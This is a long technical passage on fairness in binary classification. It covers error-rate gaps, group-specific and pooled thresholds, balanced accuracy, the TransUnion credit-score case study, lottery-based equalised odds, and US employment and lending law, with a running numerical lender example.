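This happens because people near the most accurate cut have a nearly even chance of a positive outcome. Changing the label of someone with probability r of a positive outcome adds |2r − 1| expected mistakes, which is 0 at r = 0.5, 0.1 at r = 0.55 and 0.3 at r = 0.65. Moving the cut twice as far changes about twice as many labels and doubles the average number of mistakes added per change, so the loss of accuracy is about four times as large. In group A the loss is roughly 0.12 times the square of the distance moved, or 0.003 for the half move and 0.012 for the full one.

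The quadratic rule holds only if some people are close to the threshold. None of the invented lender's applicants has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so the first override adds 0.4 expected mistakes and the loss grows linearly from the start.

### The best thresholds for a permitted gap

If allowing a small gap in error rates sacrifices much less accuracy than allowing none, a decision-maker may prefer to set a maximum gap and ask for the most accurate rule within it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed in 2017 that the best rules with exactly equal rates use a threshold for each group, but not where the thresholds lie. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived explicit forms of the best rule for any permitted gap. They treat the problem like the design of a statistical test, which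 should detect as many real effects as possible while keeping false alarms below a limit. The best rule uses the permitted gap where it gains the most accuracy, just as the best test uses the permitted false alarms where they gain the most detections.

The idea is easiest to follow for a limit on the TPR gap alone. Put a price λ on the gap, in units of accuracy. Let s be the group's share of the population and p its base rate. For members of a group with probability r, a positive label adds accuracy in proportion to s(2r − 1) and raises the group's TPR in proportion to r/p. In group A, which has the higher TPR, a positive label widens the gap, so the rule should give one only if

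s(2r − 1) > λ·r/p

In group B a positive label narrows the gap, so the right-hand side becomes −λ·r/p. Solving for r gives a threshold of s/(2s − λ/p) in A and s/(2s + λ/p) in B. Both thresholds are 0.5 when λ = 0, and as λ rises, A's increases and B's decreases. In the running example, the gap closes when λ reaches 0.115, with thresholds of 0.65 in A and 0.32 in B. These are the two groups' probabilities of a positive outcome at the common cut of 1.31.

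The penalty also measures how much accuracy is lost as the TPR gap narrows. Closing the last percentage point of the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.115 points, while closing the first lowers it by almost nothing. Zeng and colleagues proved that for every measure of disparity that is linear in the classifier's decisions, including gaps in TPR and in FPR, each further point of reduction lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Full separation needs a second penalty, for the FPR gap. If many people have exactly the same score, as at the invented lender, the best rule may again need a lottery at the threshold.

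Post-processing is only one way to reach these thresholds. Zeng and colleagues also change the training data, making some combinations of group and outcome more or less common, so that the most accurate classifier for the altered data, found without a fairness constraint, is the fair one for the real data. A third method penalises errors differently for each group during training, which moves the thresholds in the same way.

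All of this assumes that the decision-maker knows r or can estimate it well. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, warn that estimated thresholds can be very sensitive to noise, and that in small samples the estimates may leave no rule that satisfies the limits. Their method instead starts by choosing a pair of TPR and FPR values for each group, inside the convex hull of that group's ROC curve. It chooses the pairs that maximise accuracy while keeping each gap between groups below the permitted size. For limits on TPR and FPR, this is again a linear program, with two unknowns per group plus one for the middle of each permitted range. The method then finds a mixture of thresholds that produces the chosen rates while changing as few of the original decisions as possible.

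The same structure appears in other papers. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) derives equalised odds as a special case of a linear program based on each group's average "happiness" with its decisions. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the search for the optimal rule to decisions with more than two possible labels.

Thresholds also make it possible to change the fairness limit after deployment. Sakata and Fukuchi imagine that regulators tighten the fairness guidelines after a company has deployed a large language model. Retraining the model would be too expensive, but the company can find a new pair of thresholds with a quick search through the stored scores. They prove that the accuracy regained by relaxing the limit is an average over everyone, counting |2r − 1| for each person whose label changes back and zero for the rest.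 In the running example, |2r − 1| is the accuracy lost by overriding a label. The result led them to train a model whose internal features place more people near the decision boundary of the strictest rule, where a small relaxation affects many of them. On real data, their method gave better trade-offs than ordinary post-processing and was competitive with methods that retrain for every limit. However, their main results concern equal selection rates, so they don't establish that the method works as well for separation. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to recommender systems, using small add-on modules instead of thresholds.

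### When one group is harder to predict

The running example is a favourable case because the signal is equally informative in both groups. Suppose instead that positives in group B have a mean signal of 1 rather than 2, with everything else unchanged. Group B's ROC curve is then below group A's everywhere between the two corners.

| Rule | Group A: TPR, FPR | Group B: TPR, FPR | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Pooled accuracy |
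|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.841, 0.159 | 0.188, 0.030 | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.828 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.582, 0.037 | 0.582, 0.214 | 0.773 | 0.745 | 0.759 |
| Separation | 0.453, 0.132 | 0.453, 0.132 | 0.661 | 0.785 | 0.723 |

Separation now lowers overall accuracy by 10.5 points, almost nine times as much as before, and accuracy falls in both groups. Group B stays on its curve, with a threshold of 1.12. Group A has to move to a point well below its own curve, which requires a lottery. The lender could refuse everyone in A with a signal below 0.62 and lend to a random 49% of the rest, which would turn away about half of the strongest applicants. It could instead lend to everyone in A with a signal above 2.32 and to a random 12% of the others, including some of the weakest.

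Philosophers call it levelling down when someone achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Separation does a good deal of this in the example. Good borrowers in group B gain, because their TPR rises from 0.19 to 0.45. But the lender could give them the same chances by moving B's threshold to 1.12 and leaving A's alone, which would make pooled accuracy 0.813. The other 9 points of the loss come from worse decisions about group A, which help nobody in B unless the money saved goes to them, as it might if the lender has a fixed number of loans to give.

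When the groups share a curve, a lender can avoid levelling down by lowering B's cut to A's most accurate value of 1.00. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.841, and nobody in A is worse off. However, accuracy falls by 2.3 points instead of 1.2, and group B's FPR rises from 0.045 to 0.159, which means many more of its defaulters get loans. With the weaker signal, this isn't possible because no cut for group B matches A's combination of TPR and FPR.

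Hardt and colleagues write that under equalised odds a lender must classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group", which is why the criterion gives the lender such a strong incentive to get better data on that group. Even if group B made up only 1% of applicants, group A would have to be classified on B's curve, where the best accuracy A can have is 0.691. This penalty makes sense only if the lender can improve the data. If better data on the small group don't exist, everyone else will be classified less accurately indefinitely.

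### The credit-score case study

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. They used these scores, which range from 300 to 850, as a proxy for FICO scores, the standard measure of creditworthiness in the United States. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The data cover four racial groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white.

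Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their best rates, and 18% of people at that score default on some account. The study therefore uses a hypothetical lender that breaks even at a default rate of 18%, which means that lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing a good borrower. It compares five policies by profit.

| Policy | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
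|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per race, at a default rate of 18% | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per race, equal TPR | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per race, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per race, equal approval rates | 69.8% |

The race-blind policy is almost as profitable as the one that uses race, but under both, black people who would not default have a much harder time getting a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity removes that gap but reduces profit by 7.2%.

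Equalised odds costs the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity because the score predicts default less well for the minority groups than for white people. Their ROC curves are lower, so the lender has to give up its better information about white applicants. It also lends more cautiously, which makes loans slightly harder to get for good borrowers of every race. The example with the weaker signal shows the same pattern, with a loss of 6.9 points under equal opportunity and 10.5 under equalised odds.

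The ranking of the policies is more informative than the percentages, which are shares of profit, not accuracy, and depend on the assumed costs. The outcome measured is default on any of a borrower's accounts, not just the new loan. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a particular new loan is only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly. A real lender's loss could be quite different.

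### Deciding by lottery

A lottery can give two people with the same score and the same group different decisions, for no reason the lender could explain to either of them. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) makes a more specific objection, using credit scores from 0 to 100. In its example, a white applicant with a score of 49.5 and one with a score of 25 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the second is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. A higher score therefore makes no difference across most of the range, but the half-point between 24.5 and 25 raises the chance of a loan from zero to 50%.

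The other complaint is that an applicant's odds depend on race. In the example, some black applicants have a 97.2% chance of a loan and some white applicants have a 50% chance, and neither chance is available to the other group. The two groups have equal error rates on average, but no applicant faces the same lottery as someone in the other group.

Small and colleagues replace the flat probability between the thresholds with a curve that rises smoothly with the score and has a limit on its steepness, so a slightly better score always brings slightly better odds. In tests on the TransUnion data and COMPAS, they kept error rates equal across groups without losing accuracy. This removes the sudden jumps, but people with the same score can still get different decisions.

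The objection is more serious when the ROC curves are further apart. The running example needs no lottery, and the invented lender's lottery affects about one applicant in 200. But when group B has the weaker signal, the lottery determines the outcome for most good borrowers in group A. A decision-maker who finds the lottery unacceptable can require only equal opportunity, or allow a small gap between the groups' error rates.

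### Group-specific thresholds and the law

Every method so far uses the person's group at the moment of decision, which US law forbids for some decisions. Under the U.S. Code, an employer may not adjust the scores of employment tests, or "use different cutoff scores for" them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991 and has not amended it since. It was a response to "race norming", in which the Labor Department converted results on its General Aptitude Test Battery into ranks within each racial group. The Labor and Justice departments had already come to opposite conclusions about whether such adjustments were legal and fair, according to *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter from the National Academies Press.

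The ban applies to group-specific cut-offs whatever their purpose. If the signal in the running example is a test score and the groups are racial groups, the most accurate rule, with cut-offs of 1.00 and 1.69, is unlawful, and so is a correction that uses different cut-offs to equalise error rates. An employer that sees the signal x can lawfully use the single cut-off of 1.31, which satisfies separation. But an employer that sees only z, which is x with group B's values lowered by 0.69, would need cut-offs of 1.31 for group A and 0.62 for group B to make the same decisions, and that would break the law. It is less clear how the ban applies to a model trained so that one cut-off equalises error rates, since nobody adjusts a score after the test.

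Lenders face a similar restriction. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (OpenJurist) bars creditors from discriminating on the basis of race or sex, among other grounds, in any aspect of a credit transaction. Regulation B (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), which implements the Act, goes further. Under it, a creditor "shall not consider" race, colour, religion, national origin or sex at all, except where the law permits or requires it. Of the five policies in the credit-score study, only the race-blind one clearly complies, because even the maximum-profit policy sets its thresholds by race.

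The rules on credit changed in 2026, but not in a way that helps lenders equalise error rates. In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, published amendments to Regulation B that took effect on July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, they remove the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, and they restrict special-purpose credit programmes. These programmes had been the main way for lenders to take group membership into account. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the changes, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the amendments practically end such programmes for commercial lenders. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported that in August the Federal Trade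 Commission also stopped enforcing claims based on effects.

A lender therefore has less legal reason than before to look for error-rate gaps, and still may not close them with race-based thresholds. Some legal reason remains because lenders can still be liable for discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*). The amendments may not last, because two lawsuits seek to overturn them, one in the District of Columbia and one in Massachusetts. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the Massachusetts lawsuit, which Rouzer (2026) announced on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Neither lawsuit would legalise race-based thresholds in ordinary lending.

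A lender could instead use data on race to design the rule but not to decide on individual applicants. Zeng and colleagues also derive the most accurate rule for this case. It adjusts the decision for each person according to how likely they are to belong to each group, given their other features. If an address or a shopping history reveals race, the rule will treat that feature much as it would have treated race itself. Lawyers call this proxy discrimination, and the Mondaq article advises lenders to make it a focus of their compliance checks under the amended regulation. If the features reveal nothing about race, the rule avoids proxy discrimination but cannot treat the groups differently.

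## Where balanced accuracy puts the threshold

A decision-maker can choose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy instead of adding a fairness constraint to the most accurate rule. Balanced accuracy gives TPR and TNR the same weight however rare positives are. In the running example, choosing a threshold this way within each group removes the effect of the base rate, and with it the error-rate gap. The gap remains if both groups share one threshold chosen on everyone's data and the score uses group membership.

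### The base rate as the threshold

Suppose a group has N members, a base rate of p and a calibrated score, so that a person with score r has probability r of being positive. The group contains Np positives and N(1 − p) negatives. Switching this person's label from negative to positive raises the expected TPR by r/(Np) and lowers the expected TNR by (1 − r)/(N(1 − p)). Since balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, the switch helps if

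r/p > (1 − r)/(1 − p)

This simplifies to r > p. The best rule therefore labels a person positive when their probability of being positive is at least the base rate, so the threshold is 0.5 only when half the group is positive.

Accepting or rejecting people whose score equals the base rate gives the same balanced accuracy. At the invented lender, group B has a base rate of 0.30, and 90 of its applicants score exactly 0.3. Lending to them means lending to 27 more of the 300 good borrowers and 63 more of the 700 defaulters. TPR and FPR both rise by 0.09, so balanced accuracy stays at 0.80.

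Bayes' rule explains why the base rate is the dividing line. A person's odds are the group's odds times the likelihood ratio, so r equals p when the likelihood ratio is 1. The person's evidence is then equally common among positives and negatives, and it tells the decision-maker nothing. Maximising balanced accuracy means giving a positive label to anyone whose evidence points towards the positive outcome at all, however unlikely that outcome remains. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) gives a short proof that never uses the base rate. If a rule labels everyone in some region of the feature space positive, its balanced accuracy is

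½ + ½ × (share of positives in the region − share of negatives in the region)

The best region therefore contains every point where positives are at least as dense as negatives.

The difference in brackets is Youden's J, or TPR − FPR, so the same threshold maximises J and balanced accuracy. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, proposed J for comparing medical tests. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, pairs a random positive with a random negative and interprets J as the share of pairs in which only the positive gets a positive label, minus the share in which only the negative does. In the running example, with the threshold at 1.00, these shares are 70.8% and 2.5%, so J is 0.683. Statisticians call the highest value of J the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and weather forecasters call J the Peirce skill score.

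The main source for the result in machine learning is Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*. They proved that, under mild conditions, two common methods approach the best possible mean of TPR and TNR as the data grow: estimating probabilities and then picking a threshold from the data, and training with a loss that gives both classes equal weight. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, credit them with the base-rate threshold and derive it from a more general theorem, which covers every measure that is a ratio of weighted sums of the four cells of the confusion table. For some of these measures, such as the F1 score, the best threshold depends on how well the best classifier performs, but for accuracy it is always 0.5 and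 for balanced accuracy it is always the base rate.

Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, prove a version of this rule for any number of classes, which divides each class's probability by its share of the population and picks the class with the largest ratio. In their example, a person has a 70% chance of belonging to a class that makes up 80% of the population. The ratios are 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for that class and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for the other, so the rule picks the less likely class.

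Collell and colleagues stress that the result depends on the quality of the probability estimates. The estimates were good enough in one experiment, reported in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026). Researchers tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on a dataset in which they set the share of positives to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Each time, the threshold with the best balanced accuracy was close to that share. The result can also reveal a miscalibrated score. *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019), a study of solar-flare forecasts, proves that a calibrated forecast must have its highest J at the base rate. If a group's best threshold is far from its base rate, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the score is not calibrated for that group. However, a best threshold at the base rate does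 not prove that the score is calibrated.

### The price of a mistake

Balanced accuracy may look neutral between the two kinds of error, but it makes an error on the rarer class more expensive. Write TP and TN for true positives and true negatives as shares of the whole group. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP/p + TN/(1 − p))

Balanced accuracy weights each positive by 1/p and each negative by 1/(1 − p), so one miss lowers it as much as (1 − p)/p false alarms. That is one false alarm in group A of the running example, four in group B, and 19 in a group with a base rate of 0.05.

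Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that this weighting of the errors depends on how common the disease is in the population, not on anyone's judgement of the harm. Youden had written that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable, but Smits shows that this is true only if half the population has the disease. In an invented example, a test with three possible thresholds has the same sensitivity and specificity (the medical names for TPR and TNR) in two populations, one with 25% of people ill and the other with 75%. J is highest at the middle threshold in both. Maximizing J therefore counts a missed patient as three times as bad as a false alarm in the first population, but only a third as bad in the second. Someone who thinks both errors equally bad would choose the highest threshold in the first population and the middle one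 in the second.

Smits also considers groups with different base rates. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, so a doctor who maximises J separately for each sex acts as if a missed cancer, relative to a false alarm, were worse in a woman than in a man. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who believes this. The weights that J gives the two errors can still suit a particular purpose. When a disease is rare and a positive test only sends people to a doctor, it makes sense to accept many false alarms for each case found. When a disease is common and a positive test leads to invasive treatment, false alarms deserve more weight. Smits objects to people using J by default, without asking whether its weights match their own.

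### A threshold for each group

When the threshold is chosen within each group, it is a probability of 0.5 for group A of the running example and 0.2 for group B. Both thresholds correspond to a signal of x = 1.00, where the likelihood ratio is 1. Each group then has a TPR of 0.841, an FPR of 0.159 and an accuracy of 0.841, so their error rates are equal. This threshold lies midway between the average signals of negatives and positives, as *ROC curves for LDA classifiers* (2025) proves for normal signals with equal spread. For the same case, *Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays* (2026) proves that TPR and TNR are equal at the best threshold.

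The gap disappears because balanced accuracy puts the threshold where the likelihood ratio equals 1, and the base rate doesn't affect that point. The most accurate rule required stronger evidence for members of group B because their base rate is lower. Balanced accuracy gives more weight to a miss in B, which exactly cancels this effect, so people with the same signal get the same label.

The drawback is that an applicant in B with a signal of 1.05 and a 22% chance of repaying gets a loan, while an applicant in A with a signal of 0.95 and a 48% chance is refused. Maximising balanced accuracy within each group gives both groups the same signal cutoff, but not the same probability cutoff. People disagree about which of the two should be the same, and a lender could easily take a side without noticing by adopting balanced accuracy as a technical default.

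Equal error rates are possible with a smaller loss of accuracy than group-wise selection causes. The most accurate rule reaches 0.865. Group-wise selection loses 2.3 points relative to that rule, whereas the common cut of 1.31 satisfies separation and loses 1.2. The difference is much larger when positives are rarer. If the base rates are 0.2 and 0.05, group-wise selection still puts both cuts at 1.00 and its accuracy is still 0.841, but the most accurate rule reaches 0.924, and a common cut of 1.97 would satisfy separation with an accuracy of 0.918. Separation therefore accounts for only 0.6 of the 8.2 points that group-wise selection loses, and the rest comes from the heavy weight that balanced accuracy gives to misses. In return for the extra loss, the TPR is 0.841 instead of 0.511. That may be worth having, but the benefit comes from finding more positives, not from treating the groups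 alike.

### One threshold for both groups

Maximizing balanced accuracy on the pooled data gives a single threshold, that data's base rate of 0.35. In the running example, the score is group-aware, and applying one threshold to it gives very different results from using a separate threshold for each group.

| Rule | Cuts (A, B) | Group A: TPR, FPR | Group B: TPR, FPR | Pooled accuracy | Pooled balanced accuracy |
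|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (0.5 for both) | 1.00, 1.69 | 0.841, 0.159 | 0.621, 0.045 | 0.865 | 0.845 |
| Pooled base rate (0.35 for both) | 0.69, 1.38 | 0.905, 0.245 | 0.731, 0.083 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Own base rate (0.5 for A, 0.2 for B) | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.841, 0.159 | 0.841, 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.841 |

Moving the shared threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 lowers accuracy by 1.0 point, about four fifths of the drop that full equalisation would cause. The TPR gap shrinks only from 0.22 to 0.17, and the FPR gap grows from 0.11 to 0.16.

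The gaps persist because the change lowers both cuts on the signal by 0.31, so they stay 0.69 apart. People between the two cuts get a positive label if they are in A and a negative one if they are in B. The TPR gap is the share of positives in this range, and the FPR gap is the share of negatives in it. Since positives cluster around a signal of 2 and negatives around 0, moving the range down takes in fewer positives and more negatives.

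The pooled threshold has the highest pooled balanced accuracy in the table, 0.855, but its balanced accuracy is 0.830 within A and 0.824 within B. Choosing a threshold for each group raises balanced accuracy within both groups but lowers the pooled figure. This happens because 71% of all positives are in A and 62% of all negatives are in B, so a classifier can increase pooled balanced accuracy by assigning positive labels more readily in A and negative labels more readily in B. Doing so uses group membership as evidence, which creates the gap in error rates.

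A pooled threshold also makes the treatment of one group depend on the size of the other. If group B made up 90% of applicants instead of half, the pooled base rate would be 0.23. The cut for group A would fall from 0.69 to 0.40, and its FPR would rise from 0.245 to 0.346, even though its members had not changed.

With base rates of 0.2 and 0.05, the pooled threshold is 0.125, and the effects are larger.

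| Threshold for both groups | Base rate 0.2: TPR, FPR | Base rate 0.05: TPR, FPR | TPR gap | FPR gap | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.621, 0.045 | 0.318, 0.007 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.924 |
| 0.125 | 0.900, 0.236 | 0.692, 0.067 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.856 |

Per 1,000 people, the lower threshold reduces misses from 55 to 18 but raises false alarms from 21 to 126. The groups' miss rates are now closer, so if a positive label means a loan, good borrowers are refused at more similar rates across groups. But the false alarm rates are much further apart, which in pretrial detention means a much larger gap in how often harmless people are jailed.

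These gaps arise only because the score uses group membership. A lender who computes probabilities from the signal alone and sets the threshold at 0.35 gets a cut of 1.00 for everyone. Like any single cut on this signal, it leaves no gap, but its accuracy is 0.841, compared with 0.852 for the cut at 1.31.

### Equal balanced accuracy without equal error rates

Separation always makes balanced accuracy equal across groups. If TPR and TNR are the same in every group, so is their mean. Accuracy behaves differently because it depends on the base rate:

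accuracy = TNR + p × (TPR − TNR)

Under separation, only p varies between groups, so the accuracies of groups A and B differ by

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − TNR)

At the common cut of 1.31, accuracy is 0.830 in A and 0.875 in B, a difference of 0.3 × (0.755 − 0.905) = −0.045. At a cut of 1.00, TPR and TNR are equal, so the accuracies are too. Groups with different base rates can have equal error rates and equal accuracy only if TPR equals TNR.

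Equal balanced accuracy does not imply separation. The invented lender has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 in both groups, but both its error-rate gaps are 0.10. If it lowers group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, group B's balanced accuracy remains 0.80, but its TPR becomes 0.79 and its FPR 0.19, each within 0.01 of group A's. Both thresholds maximize group B's balanced accuracy, so software that optimizes only that measure could choose either, and the size of the gaps would depend on how it breaks ties.

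Choosing each group's threshold to maximise its balanced accuracy equalises error rates only if the groups' best points on their ROC curves coincide. Balanced accuracy is highest where the curve has a slope of 1. If the groups share a smooth, strictly concave curve, they have the same single best point, whatever their base rates. If the curves differ, the best points usually differ too, because maximising balanced accuracy does not favour points where the curves cross.

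Suppose again that positives in group B have a mean signal of 1 instead of 2. Group-wise selection then puts B's threshold at 0.5, where the most accurate rule would put it if half of B were positive. Compared with the most accurate rule for the actual base rates, this reduces the TPR gap from 0.65 to 0.15, but the FPR gap rises from 0.13 to 0.15 and accuracy falls from 0.828 to 0.766. Choosing thresholds by balanced accuracy removes the part of the gap that came from the base rates, and the rest comes from B's weaker signal.

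*FairREAD* (2024), which presents a method for classifying medical images, uses a related rule that sets each subgroup's threshold where TPR and TNR are as close as possible. If they are exactly equal, accuracy in the subgroup equals balanced accuracy whatever the base rate. This threshold also maximises balanced accuracy when the signals are normal with equal spread, but it may not in other cases. The rule doesn't equalise error rates between subgroups either. In the example with the weaker signal, it would select the same thresholds and leave the same two gaps of 0.15.

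In a small group, the threshold with the best measured balanced accuracy may be far from the true optimum. A group of 200 people with a base rate of 0.05, for example, contains ten positives, so its measured TPR moves in steps of 0.1. If the score is calibrated, a decision-maker can instead use the group's base rate as the threshold, since a base rate is easier to estimate than two error rates at every possible threshold.

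### A different measure with the same name

Some fairness researchers use "balanced accuracy" for the mean of the groups' accuracies. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, define it this way and choose the thresholds of their credit-scoring models to maximise it on validation data, meaning data that they held back from training. The same three researchers repeat the definition in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026). For two groups it is

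½ × (accuracy in A) + ½ × (accuracy in B)

Mean group accuracy corrects for small groups but not for rare outcomes. A group that makes up 1% of the population counts as much as one that makes up 99%, but accuracy within each group still depends mostly on the more common outcome. If two groups have base rates of 0.2 and 0.05, a rule that labels everybody negative has a mean group accuracy of 0.875, while the mean of its TPR and TNR is 0.50.

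The measure also leaves the best threshold at 0.5 if the score is calibrated within each group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that the most accurate threshold for such a score is the same in every group. That threshold therefore also maximises any average of the groups' accuracies, so the error-rate gaps are the same as under the most accurate rule.

The weighting of groups matters when the score is not calibrated within groups. Suppose the lender in the running example must use one cut on the signal for everyone, and group B is only 10% of applicants. The cut with the highest overall accuracy is 1.06, which suits group A. Weighting the groups equally gives the small group as much influence on the rule as the large one, and moves the cut to 1.31. This may well be fairer, but in a different sense from equal error rates.

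*The more the merrier* measures separation with a printed formula that adds the difference between the groups' FPRs to the difference between their FNRs, then takes half the absolute value of the sum. Because FPR + FNR equals 2 minus twice the mean of TPR and TNR, the result is the absolute difference between the groups' balanced accuracies in the ordinary sense. It is zero for the invented lender, whose gaps in TPR and FPR are both 0.10. The accompanying text describes an average of two absolute values, which would not cancel, so the printed formula may be a mistake. Readers need to know which version produced the near-zero separation scores that many models in the study have.

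### Training with balanced error

A decision-maker can also aim for balanced accuracy while training the model. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train neural networks to minimise the "balanced error rate". They define this as FPR + FNR, the sum of the two rates rather than their mean, so it equals 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy).

Their network converts a person's features into an internal representation, a list of numbers, and predicts the outcome from it. Two other networks, called adversaries, predict the person's group from the representation, one for people with a positive outcome and the other for people with a negative one. The main network is trained to predict the outcome while making the adversaries fail. It uses people's group labels only during training, so it avoids group-specific thresholds when making decisions.

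The adversaries, not the balanced error, produce separation. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, every classifier that uses only the representation satisfies separation. The signal x in the running example is such a representation. Training with balanced error then determines which classifier the network learns, and on x it would favour the cut at 1.00 over the one at 1.31.

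Given separation, a small balanced error guarantees a reasonably small error rate in each group. A group's error rate is an average of FPR and FNR, weighted by its shares of negatives and positives, so it can't exceed their sum. Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the accuracy gap that holds for any classifier:

accuracy gap ≤ base-rate gap × balanced error + 2 × the larger error-rate gap

This limit can be far from the actual accuracy gap. With both cuts at 1.00 in the running example, the limit is 0.095, but the actual gap is zero.

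Separation also limits the gap in selection rates between groups, which equals J times the difference in base rates. Because J is at most 1, the gap is never larger than a perfect classifier would produce. With both cuts at 1.00, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30, a gap of 0.20, whereas the base rates differ by 0.30. Collot and colleagues use the same relation to show how an imperfect judge makes real differences between language models look smaller. None of these results guarantees high accuracy, or that training will produce a representation with the required property.

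Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally intractable, so Zhao and colleagues minimise a standard smooth loss in which each class has a weight inversely proportional to its share of the data. This weighting changes the meaning of the scores. If the base rate is 0.2, a person with a 20% chance of being positive gets a score of about 0.5, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 already maximises balanced accuracy. An analyst who lowers the threshold to 0.2 corrects for the rarity of positives twice, and labels people positive even when their chance of being positive is as low as about 6%.

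Zhao and colleagues tested the method on census data in which 31% of men and 11% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. To isolate the effect of the balanced error, they also trained a version with the same adversaries but an ordinary loss for predicting income. Both versions had small gaps in error rates between men and women, but with the ordinary loss their accuracy still differed by about 0.12. If separation had held exactly, that difference would mean FPR and FNR were about 0.6 apart. With the balanced error and the strongest weight on the adversaries, the accuracy gap almost vanished, but the sum of the two groups' error rates was higher than with the ordinary loss.

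The second test used COMPAS data, where 40% of white and 53% of Black defendants reoffended. Positives and negatives are almost equally common in this data, so balanced error and ordinary error are nearly the same. Accuracy fell less with this method than with the other fair-representation methods in the comparison, and slightly less than with the version of it that used the ordinary loss.

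## How the error-rate gap changes as the threshold moves

Lowering the shared threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 in the running example narrowed the TPR gap and widened the FPR gap. Other thresholds give very different TPR and FPR gaps, even though the score and the people stay the same.

### One score, many gaps

In the running example, the group-aware score is each person's true probability of being positive. With one threshold t for both groups, a person gets a positive label if their signal is at least

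x = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p) + ½ ln(t/(1 − t))

The middle term depends only on the group's base rate, and the last term only on the threshold t. Changing t therefore moves both groups' cuts by the same distance. They stay ½ ln 4 = 0.69 apart because the odds of a positive outcome are four times as high in group A as in group B.

| Threshold | Cuts (A, B) | Group A: TPR, FPR | Group B: TPR, FPR | TPR gap | FPR gap |
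|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.30, 3.99 | 0.097, 0.000 | 0.023, 0.000 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.79 | 1.66, 2.36 | 0.632, 0.048 | 0.361, 0.009 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 1.00, 1.69 | 0.841, 0.159 | 0.621, 0.045 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.35 | 0.69, 1.38 | 0.905, 0.245 | 0.731, 0.083 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.31, 1.00 | 0.955, 0.379 | 0.841, 0.159 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.06 | −0.38, 0.32 | 0.991, 0.646 | 0.954, 0.375 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
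| 0.01 | −1.30, −0.60 | 1.000, 0.903 | 0.995, 0.727 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The TPR gap is largest at a threshold of about 0.79, where the band between the two cuts is centred on 2, the mean signal of positives. The FPR gap is largest at about 0.06, where the band is centred on 0, the mean for negatives. Both gaps peak at 0.27 and disappear at the extreme thresholds, where everyone gets the same label.

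Between the two peaks, lowering the threshold shifts the gap between groups from missed positives (good borrowers refused) to false alarms (defaulters accepted). At 0.79, the groups differ mainly in the share of good borrowers the lender refuses, which is 64% in group B and 37% in group A. At 0.06, the lender accepts nearly all good borrowers in both groups, but also 65% of defaulters in group A and 38% in group B.

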